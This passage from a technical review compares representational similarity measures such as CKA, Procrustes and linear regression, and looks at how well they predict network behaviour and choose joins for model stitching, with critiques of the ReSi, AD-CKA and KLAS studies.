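| | Language | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| | Vision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Shortcuts | Graphs | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| | Language | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| | Vision | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Augmentation | Graphs | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| | Language | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
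| | Vision | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Layers | Graphs | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Language | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| | Vision | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Each of the five measures ranks first or ties for first in at least one row. Across all the tests, CKA ranks first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. The Procrustes distance is consistently in the top half, while SVCCA does not stand out.

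The best measure for vision is Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use for this purpose. For each input, it finds the ten inputs with the most similar activations in each network, then divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Unlike CKA, it doesn't measure how an input relates to distant inputs.

PWCCA orders the layers of BERT and GraphSAGE perfectly but almost fails on ResNet-18. It also did poorly on convolutional networks in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test.

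Scaling representations to the same overall size before comparing them can matter as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes the Procrustes distance both with and without this step. Skipping it changes the correlation with output differences from 0.63 to −0.18 for GraphSAGE and raises the random-label result from 0.49 to 0.86 for BERT. The size of a network's activations is evidently related to how it trained, but not always to its predictions.

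The random-label test is also questionable, because networks have little reason to memorise random labels in the same way. In the graph experiments, each seed even had its own set of random labels. A measure that rates two such networks as dissimilar may be correct, but it scores lower on the test. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge more generally that nobody can fully control what a network learns, and that two networks with identical behaviour may still work differently inside.

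### CKA, Procrustes and linear regression as guides to behaviour

Linear regression is the measure in ReSi closest to direct matching. It fits the same least-squares map, but its score is the share of variance explained, and it never passes the mapped activations through the receiver. The table averages the correlations for linear regression, CKA and Procrustes over every combination of architecture and dataset for which all three have a value. The language results use the token that feeds the classifier.

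| Domain | Combinations | Difference in | CKA | Procrustes | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 10 | Accuracy | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| | | Outputs | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Language | 6 | Accuracy | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| | | Outputs | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Vision | 12 | Accuracy | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| | | Outputs | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

CKA and Procrustes do better than linear regression in most rows, but none of the three predicts behaviour well here. One reason is that networks differing only in their seed usually have similar accuracy, so there is little difference to predict.

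Part of the lead in vision comes from one case, the larger vision transformer on CIFAR-100. In that case, CKA has a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy differences and Procrustes has 0.88, and 19 of the 24 measures exceed 0.6. Each network is in nine of the 45 pairs, so one or two networks that trained unusually could produce this pattern. Without this case, the averages for outputs in vision are 0.22 for CKA, 0.24 for Procrustes and 0.16 for linear regression, and the lead on accuracy disappears.

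Linear regression is also at a disadvantage on SST-2 because the validation set has only 872 sentences. BERT's last layer has 768 neurons, so a linear map from pure noise would explain about 88% of the variance on the inputs used to fit it. SmolLM2, the largest language model in ReSi, has 2,048 neurons in its last layer, enough to fit any target perfectly. Scoring the map on new inputs would be fairer.

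*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo and colleagues, 2024) compared eight similarity measures on vision models with a range of behavioural measures, and found a similar ranking. Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance corresponded well with behaviour, while linear predictivity, the regression score common in neuroscience, corresponded only moderately. CKA and Procrustes were also better at separating trained networks from untrained ones. The ReSi results show a difference in the same direction but give less reason to think it is large.

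### Comparing several layers at once

Each of these scores compares only two layers, but a network's predictions depend on every layer. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) extends CKA to several layers and tests the extended score on ReSi's accuracy and output tests.

Their method starts from the table of dot products between inputs, $S = XX^{\top}$, and turns it into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input:

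$$P = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} + \alpha\, HSH$$

The first term gives each of the $n$ inputs the same probability. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, so the second term raises the probability of moving between inputs that the layer represents similarly and lowers it between others. The factor $\alpha$ is the largest value that keeps every probability nonnegative. CKA between two such matrices equals ordinary CKA, because centring removes the uniform term and scaling by $\alpha$ does not change CKA.

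The method combines layers by multiplying their matrices, so each step of the walk makes one move according to the first layer, one according to the second, and so on. Inputs that are close in only one layer should contribute less than inputs close in all of them. AD-CKA, named after alternating diffusion, is the CKA between the two networks' matrix products. A simpler variant, multi-scale CKA, takes more than one step with a single layer's matrix.

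| Test | Network | CKA | Best of ReSi's 24 measures | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | BERT, SST-2 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| | SmolLM2, SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| | ResNet-34, ImageNet | −0.07 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| | VGG11, ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| | VGG19, ImageNet | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
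| | Smaller ViT, ImageNet | −0.26 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| | Larger ViT, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Outputs | BERT, SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | SmolLM2, SST-2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The ImageNet rows use the 100-class version. Using several layers helps most with accuracy in BERT and with outputs in SmolLM2, and makes no difference for vision transformers. On SmolLM2 outputs, a multi-layer version based on distance correlation, a relative of CKA, reaches 0.74. Multi-scale CKA improves slightly on CKA for ResNet-18 (0.38) and ResNet-101 (0.18).

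Khandaita and Gerken used a different set of layers for nearly every combination of network and test. For BERT, they combined five layers spread over the whole network in the accuracy test but only the last two in the output test. If they chose the layers by looking at the same correlations, the gains are probably too high.

AD-CKA was also evaluated on Ding and colleagues' stress tests, on which earlier measures did badly. Its Spearman correlation is 0.41 for antonyms, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes, and 0.20 for numbers, compared with 0.12 for CKA. (Judging by Ding and colleagues' values, the headings for Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau seem to be swapped in the paper reporting these results.) Stitching tries to locate the layer where two networks diverge, which a score for a whole network cannot do.

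### Does freer fitting make models harder to tell apart?

Stitching and linear regression both adjust one representation before evaluating it. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) studied how such adjustment affects a comparison whose correct answer is known. They examined how well 20 vision models account for human similarity judgments, which poses much the same fitting problem.

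The human data came from 4.5 million trials in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. For each model, the researchers learned a square matrix $W$ that transforms the activations $X$ of its final representational layer, and computed new similarities $S = (XW)(XW)^{\top}$. The probability that picture $a$ is the odd one out among $a$, $b$ and $c$ is then

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

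so $a$ is the likely choice when $b$ and $c$ resemble each other most. The temperature $T$ sets how random the choices are. The arrangement resembles task loss matching, with this fixed formula in place of the receiver's later layers.

After fitting all 20 models to the human data, the researchers used each in turn to generate artificial choices that were as inconsistent as those of real people. They then refitted every model to these choices and checked which one best predicted choices about new pictures. A sound method should pick the model that generated the data. They repeated this 30 times per model for each dataset size, which gave 600 simulations per size.

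More data helped, but even with millions of trials, the model that had generated the data won less than 80% of the time, though this was well above the 5% expected from guessing. The errors were systematic, with some models tending to win on data that others had generated. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to how fitting changes a model's geometry and to the effective dimensionality of the fitted activations. Fitting improved predictions of the real human choices but also reduced the differences between models.

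More flexible fitting can therefore make it harder to identify the correct model, but the 80% figure does not apply to stitching, because people agree with the majority choice on only about two-thirds of trials, whereas a frozen network gives the same activations every time. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier study by Han and colleagues that used noiseless activations. In that study, CKA ranked the true architecture first whenever it was among the candidates, while linear regression tested on new data identified most architectures but not all. When the true architecture was absent, CKA was somewhat more likely than regression to confuse convolutional networks with transformers.

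### Networks that rely on different cues

A stitching layer trained on the task has even more freedom, since it only has to produce the right answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that classifiers can be stitched together even when very different biases lead them to rely on different features of the input. They also stitched networks trained on unrelated tasks and types of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. They concluded that representations can be functionally aligned yet contain very different information.

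ReSi applies a related test, based on shortcuts, to the similarity scores. On the 100 ImageNet classes, CKA and Procrustes separated the groups perfectly for all five convolutional networks and the smaller vision transformer. For the larger transformer, CKA scored 0.87 and Procrustes scored 0.99. SVCCA ranged from 0.28 to 0.68. The test was harder for language models, where CKA ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 and Procrustes from 0.43 to 1.00.

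It is tempting to conclude that CKA detects a reliance on different cues and stitching does not. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose each input has a colour $c$ and a shape $s$, which equal +1 or −1 independently of each other. The source's layer holds $(10c, s)$ and its later layers answer by colour. The receiver's layer holds $(c, 10s)$ and its later layers answer by shape. The two original networks disagree on half of all inputs, and linear CKA is

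$$\frac{10^2 + 10^2}{10^4 + 1} \approx 0.02$$

A stitching layer can divide the first neuron by 10 and multiply the second by 10, which gives the receiver exactly its own activations, so the penalty is zero. The source contains all the information the receiver uses, even though the source's own later layers respond to something else. CKA is sensitive to the difference in the neurons' relative scale, which the stitching layer removes.

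Both CKA and stitching results also depend on the choice of inputs. If the source represents only colour and the receiver only shape, CKA is 1 and the stitch is perfect on inputs where colour and shape always agree, but CKA is 0 and the stitch performs at chance on inputs where they vary independently. Neither method can separate two cues that always occur together. ReSi avoids this problem by adding random shortcuts to the test inputs, so that the dot's colour no longer indicates the class. Athanasiadis and colleagues used a network that relied on a single pixel to show that stitching depends on the choice of images.

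The two results also measure different things. ReSi tests only whether same-group pairs score higher than mixed pairs, so CKA would pass with 0.81 for same-group pairs and 0.79 for mixed pairs. A stitch between differently biased networks can succeed without any comparison to same-bias pairs. If same-bias pairs stitched slightly better, stitching could pass ReSi's test too. There is some reason to expect direct matching scored by distance to pass, because linear regression scored 0.92 or higher in the shortcut test on the 100 ImageNet classes for every network except the smaller vision transformer (0.57).

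### The missing comparison

Neither ReSi nor the diffusion-geometry study includes stitching with task loss matching, so their rankings cannot show whether it tracks predictions and learned features better than CKA or Procrustes does. Balogh and Jelasity compared task loss matching with CKA, but only on how well each finds the corresponding layer.

Adding stitching to ReSi would be computationally feasible. Fifteen networks in three groups form 105 pairs, and each pair needs a stitching layer in each direction, so one test on one combination of architecture and dataset needs 210 layers. That is far fewer than the roughly 40,000 that Balogh and Jelasity trained or fitted.

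The choice of layer is a bigger obstacle to a fair test. ReSi compares last hidden layers, where stitching works much like probing, so the test would have to join the networks at an earlier layer. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that researchers could extend their tests to earlier layers by training probes there and checking that the probes show the same pattern of behaviour as the full networks. With that check, researchers could test stitching and the similarity scores on the same networks, inputs and layers.

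## Predicting which stitches will work

Some researchers stitch networks together to build new ones rather than to compare them. Joining the early layers of a small network to the later layers of a large one gives a network of intermediate size, which suits a device that cannot run the large one fast enough. Two networks with 12 blocks each allow 144 joins, and testing each one requires training, so these researchers want a score that is quick to compute and predicts which joins will be accurate. They don't need the joined layers to be similar in any deeper sense.

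In *Stitchable Neural Networks*, Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023) chose joins by position, using families of pretrained image classifiers that come in several sizes, such as the tiny, small and base Swin transformers. They joined only networks adjacent in size, and only blocks at about the same relative depth. The depth restriction draws on Kornblith and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers have similar representations. At each training step, they picked one stitched network at random and updated all its weights, including those of the pretrained parts. Training only the stitching layers worked well for some joins but not for others.

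### How KLAS scores a join

Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, replaced the position rule with a score that compares predictions. They train a linear probe after every block of each network to name the class of the image. For any two blocks, they then compare the probes' class probabilities using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

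$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose the receiver's probe gives an image a probability of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for horse. If the source's probe gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.03$$

If the source's probe instead favours dog, with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37.

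The average over many images, $\Omega$, measures the mismatch between the source's block and the receiver's block. Sanyal and colleagues divide it by a second average, $\Sigma$, the divergence between the receiver's block and the next block in the same network:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Omega}{\Sigma}$$

A low $\Gamma$ predicts a good stitch. The reasoning is that a block that changes the predictions a lot can also compensate for a larger mismatch. In the example, if the next block's probe gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, $\Sigma$ is about 0.10, so $\Gamma$ is about 0.26 for the first source and 3.6 for the second.

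KLAS chooses which networks to stitch by comparing their final outputs. It then groups the possible stitches by the compute they require and keeps the best in each group, plus any whose score is within 5% of the best.

Sanyal and colleagues describe KL divergence as a measure of both representational and functional similarity, but it is closer to functional similarity because it depends on the activations only through the probes' predictions. An invertible affine change to a layer does not alter what the best linear probe can predict, and an affine stitching layer can undo the same change. In the two-neuron examples from the theory section, the divergence would be zero for the shared-signal pair and large for the shared-nuisance pair. This ranking agrees with stitching and is the reverse of CKA's.

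### Results on Swin and other networks

Sanyal and colleagues found that joining Swin-tiny directly to Swin-base was up to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than following the position rule and going through Swin-small, using the same amount of compute. They checked how many of these tiny-to-base joins they would have selected using each measure. They separately calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against compute for the networks they selected using each measure.

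| Method of choosing joins | Overlap with the tiny-to-base set | Equivalent out of 18 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 5.5% | 1 | 0.8124 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.2% | 4 | 0.8023 |
| Mean squared error | 27.8% | 5 | 0.7564 |
| Direct matching | 33.3% | 6 | 0.7642 |
| Position rule | 61.1% | 11 | 0.8345 |
| KLAS | 88.9% | 16 | 0.8950 |

They also correlated each score with the drop in accuracy from the receiver's original network to the stitched one. Spearman's rho was 0.81 for the KLAS score, 0.37 for mean squared error and 0.21 for CKA. (Higher CKA should go with a smaller drop, so they presumably reversed its sign.) Training the probes on shuffled labels reduced the KLAS correlation to 0.16, while computing CKA within each class and averaging the results raised the CKA correlation to 0.46. Much of KLAS's advantage therefore comes from the labels, which ordinary CKA doesn't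 use.

Across several families of image classifiers, KLAS gave up to 1.21 points more accuracy than the position rule with the same amount of computation, or the same accuracy with 1.33 times less computation. The gains were 0.1 to 0.9 points for labeling every pixel of an image. Sanyal and colleagues also stitched the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model to the 3-billion-parameter version. In two comparisons with a rule that counts layers, KLAS raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, from 0.576 to 0.593 and from 0.631 to 0.645.

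### Problems with the overlap test

The overlap percentages are all multiples of one eighteenth, allowing for rounding, so the target set probably contains only 18 joins. Direct matching beats mean squared error by one join. Swin-tiny has 12 blocks and Swin-base has 24, which makes 288 pairs. Choosing 18 pairs at random would match about one join in the target set, the same number as CKA. The real chance level is higher, because Sanyal and colleagues allow joins only between blocks in the same stage of the network.

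The target set also comes from a rule rather than an exhaustive search. Sanyal and colleagues applied the depth rule to the tiny and base networks and showed that the resulting set was better than the one that goes through Swin-small. They did not show that these were the best 18 joins between the two networks, so a measure would score lower if it picked better ones.

The position rule's score of 61.1% is hard to explain. The full rule never joins tiny to base, so its overlap should be zero, but the depth rule alone should score 100% because it generated the target set. Perhaps the count compared block positions and ignored which networks the blocks came from.

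Overlap is also a poor guide to the quality of the chosen joins. Of the four alternative similarity measures, CKA has the lowest overlap but the largest area under the curve, and ranking the four by overlap almost reverses their ranking by area. KLAS is clearly ahead of all four on both. CKA also correlated less with the drop in accuracy than mean squared error did, yet the networks chosen by CKA had the larger area under the curve.

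Some of the competing measures are defined in ways that make them weak predictors. Cross-entropy, as Sanyal and colleagues define it, is the loss of the source's probe and does not involve the receiver. Mean squared error subtracts one network's activations from the other's, although their neurons have no common order and the two Swin networks differ in width. Direct matching uses the leftover distance without adjusting for the size of the receiver's activations, so a layer with large activations looks like a bad place to join.

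Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement on Swin came from choosing different networks to join. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the networks that the position rule uses and let KLAS choose only the blocks, the area rose from 0.835 to 0.842. Joining tiny directly to base accounts for the remaining rise to 0.895. KLAS chooses which networks to join from their final outputs, so that choice has little bearing on how to compare internal layers.

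KL divergence alone was not enough either. Selecting the joins with the lowest divergence, without dividing by $\Sigma$ or spreading the selection over different amounts of compute, did worse than the position rule on Swin and DeiT, another family of vision transformers. The correlations above compare the full KLAS score with plain CKA, and CKA might also improve if adjusted for the receiving block.

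Differences in compute could also inflate the correlations. Pan and colleagues found that accuracy rises fairly smoothly as more blocks come from the larger network, so a score that only tracked the proportion of blocks from each network would correlate with the drop in accuracy. Correlations among stitched networks that use similar amounts of compute would be more convincing.

Sanyal and colleagues also misreport two earlier results. Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, not task loss matching as Sanyal and colleagues write. Sanyal and colleagues also cite Csiszárik and colleagues as finding no correlation between CKA and accuracy across different joins. That experiment tracked CKA at one join while its stitching layer trained, so it cannot show whether CKA would rank different joins correctly.

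### Systems that choose joins by CKA

Other researchers have used CKA to choose joins with some success. In *StitchNet*, Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues (2023) cut five ImageNet classifiers into 48 fragments and assembled new networks from them. They fitted each join by least squares and did no further training. At each join, they computed linear CKA between the activations the next fragment would receive and those it normally receives. They multiplied these values across all the joins in a network and abandoned any network whose product fell to 0.5 or below.

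This procedure used 32 pictures of cats and dogs to produce 89 networks. The best network told cats from dogs with 95% accuracy, compared with 85% for the best original classifier. Networks with an overall CKA above 0.9 were accurate, but so were some with much lower values. Teerapittayanon and colleagues therefore treat CKA as a way to eliminate bad candidates, and do not expect every good network to have a high score.

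The evidence for this is limited because they did not build the networks that CKA eliminated, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Multiplying the CKA values also penalises networks with many joins, since two joins at 0.9 give 0.81. 32 images are also very few for CKA. For pure noise in a layer of 1,000 neurons, the formula in the first section gives a chance level of about 0.97. Real activations have a lower chance level, but the raw values are still likely to be too high.

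In *Deep Model Reassembly*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested the relationship more directly. They defined the similarity of two blocks as the CKA between their inputs plus the CKA between their outputs. They then replaced the third or fourth stage of a ResNet-50 with blocks from three other networks, and trained only the stitching layer and the final classifier. Replacements from the same stage gave at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was not proportional to similarity, but among replacement blocks from the same network, the more similar ones gave higher accuracy.

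In their full system, Yang and colleagues used this similarity to divide 30 pretrained models into groups of interchangeable blocks, then used a different score to choose among combinations. They tested the grouping at one size limit. With the blocks frozen, the assembled network reached 72.0%, compared with 70.5% when they cut the networks at random. The random version also ignored the order of the blocks, so preserving that order may account for some of the 1.5-point gain.

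*ReStNet* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on CKA. Among the pairs of layers that fit a size limit, the system joins two networks at the pair with the highest CKA, and it trains only the stitching layer. This assumes that CKA can be used to find the best join, not just rule out bad ones.

### What could reconcile the findings

One difference is how much the candidates vary. StitchNet selects from fragments of very different networks, and Yang and colleagues compared blocks from different stages, so CKA could help by detecting large mismatches. KLAS has to select from similar blocks within one stage of a transformer, and CKA was already poor at finding corresponding layers between vision transformers.

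Experiments on matching images with text support this explanation. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, gave every image the caption of a similar image. CKA between the image and text representations was 0.66, compared with 0.46 when they kept 80% of the captions in place and shuffled the rest at random. Pairs of captions that were among each other's ten nearest neighbours made up 1.7% of all pairs but contributed only 0.26% of CKA. CKA therefore mainly reflects broad groupings, whereas a stitch may depend on finer distinctions.

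Broad groupings can still be enough to choose between networks. Weng and colleagues took 36 pairs of frozen image and text encoders and trained small maps to bring each pair's outputs into a common space, much as a stitching layer would. CKA measured before training predicted how well each pair would later match images with captions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.53 to 0.60. A version of CKA restricted to the ten nearest neighbours reached 0.68 to 0.74, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 for a short trial of the training itself. Among 22 models that had already learned to match images with text, however, CKA's correlation with performance was −0.40 on one dataset and 0.22 on another.

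The score that predicts best also depends on what is being chosen. The proportion of nearest neighbours that two encoders share hardly predicted which of the 36 pairs would do well (0.07 to 0.13). But *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) reports that a similar measure correlates strongly with performance when the choice is which layers of two encoders to join with a linear map. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), which aligns two sets of representations without matched examples, CKA was the better predictor.

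Fine-tuning is another difference between KLAS and the systems that use CKA. StitchNet fits its joins by least squares, and a geometric score should predict the success of a geometric fit fairly well. Sanyal and colleagues say in one place that their method trains only the stitching layers, but they follow Pan and colleagues' settings, which update every weight for 50 passes through the data. Four of Yang and colleagues' assembled networks, of increasing size, had accuracies of 41.2%, 60.5%, 72.0% and 78.6% with the pretrained blocks frozen. Training all the weights for the same number of passes gave 76.9%, 79.6%, 81.3% and 82.4%. Fine-tuning reduced the range from 37 points to less than 6, so a score that predicts accuracy with frozen blocks may not predict the small differences that remain after fine-tuning. KLAS's success is therefore evidence about which networks train well after joining,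 and only indirectly about which frozen halves are compatible.

CKA may rank sources for one receiver better than it ranks joins into different receivers. Yang and colleagues found a correct ranking only when the replacement blocks came from the same network. KL divergence beat the position rule only after being adjusted for the receiving block. The KLAS study calculated its low correlation for CKA by pooling joins into many blocks. Recomputing the correlation separately for each receiving block, first with frozen halves and then after fine-tuning, would show how much of the disagreement comes from pooling and how much from training.
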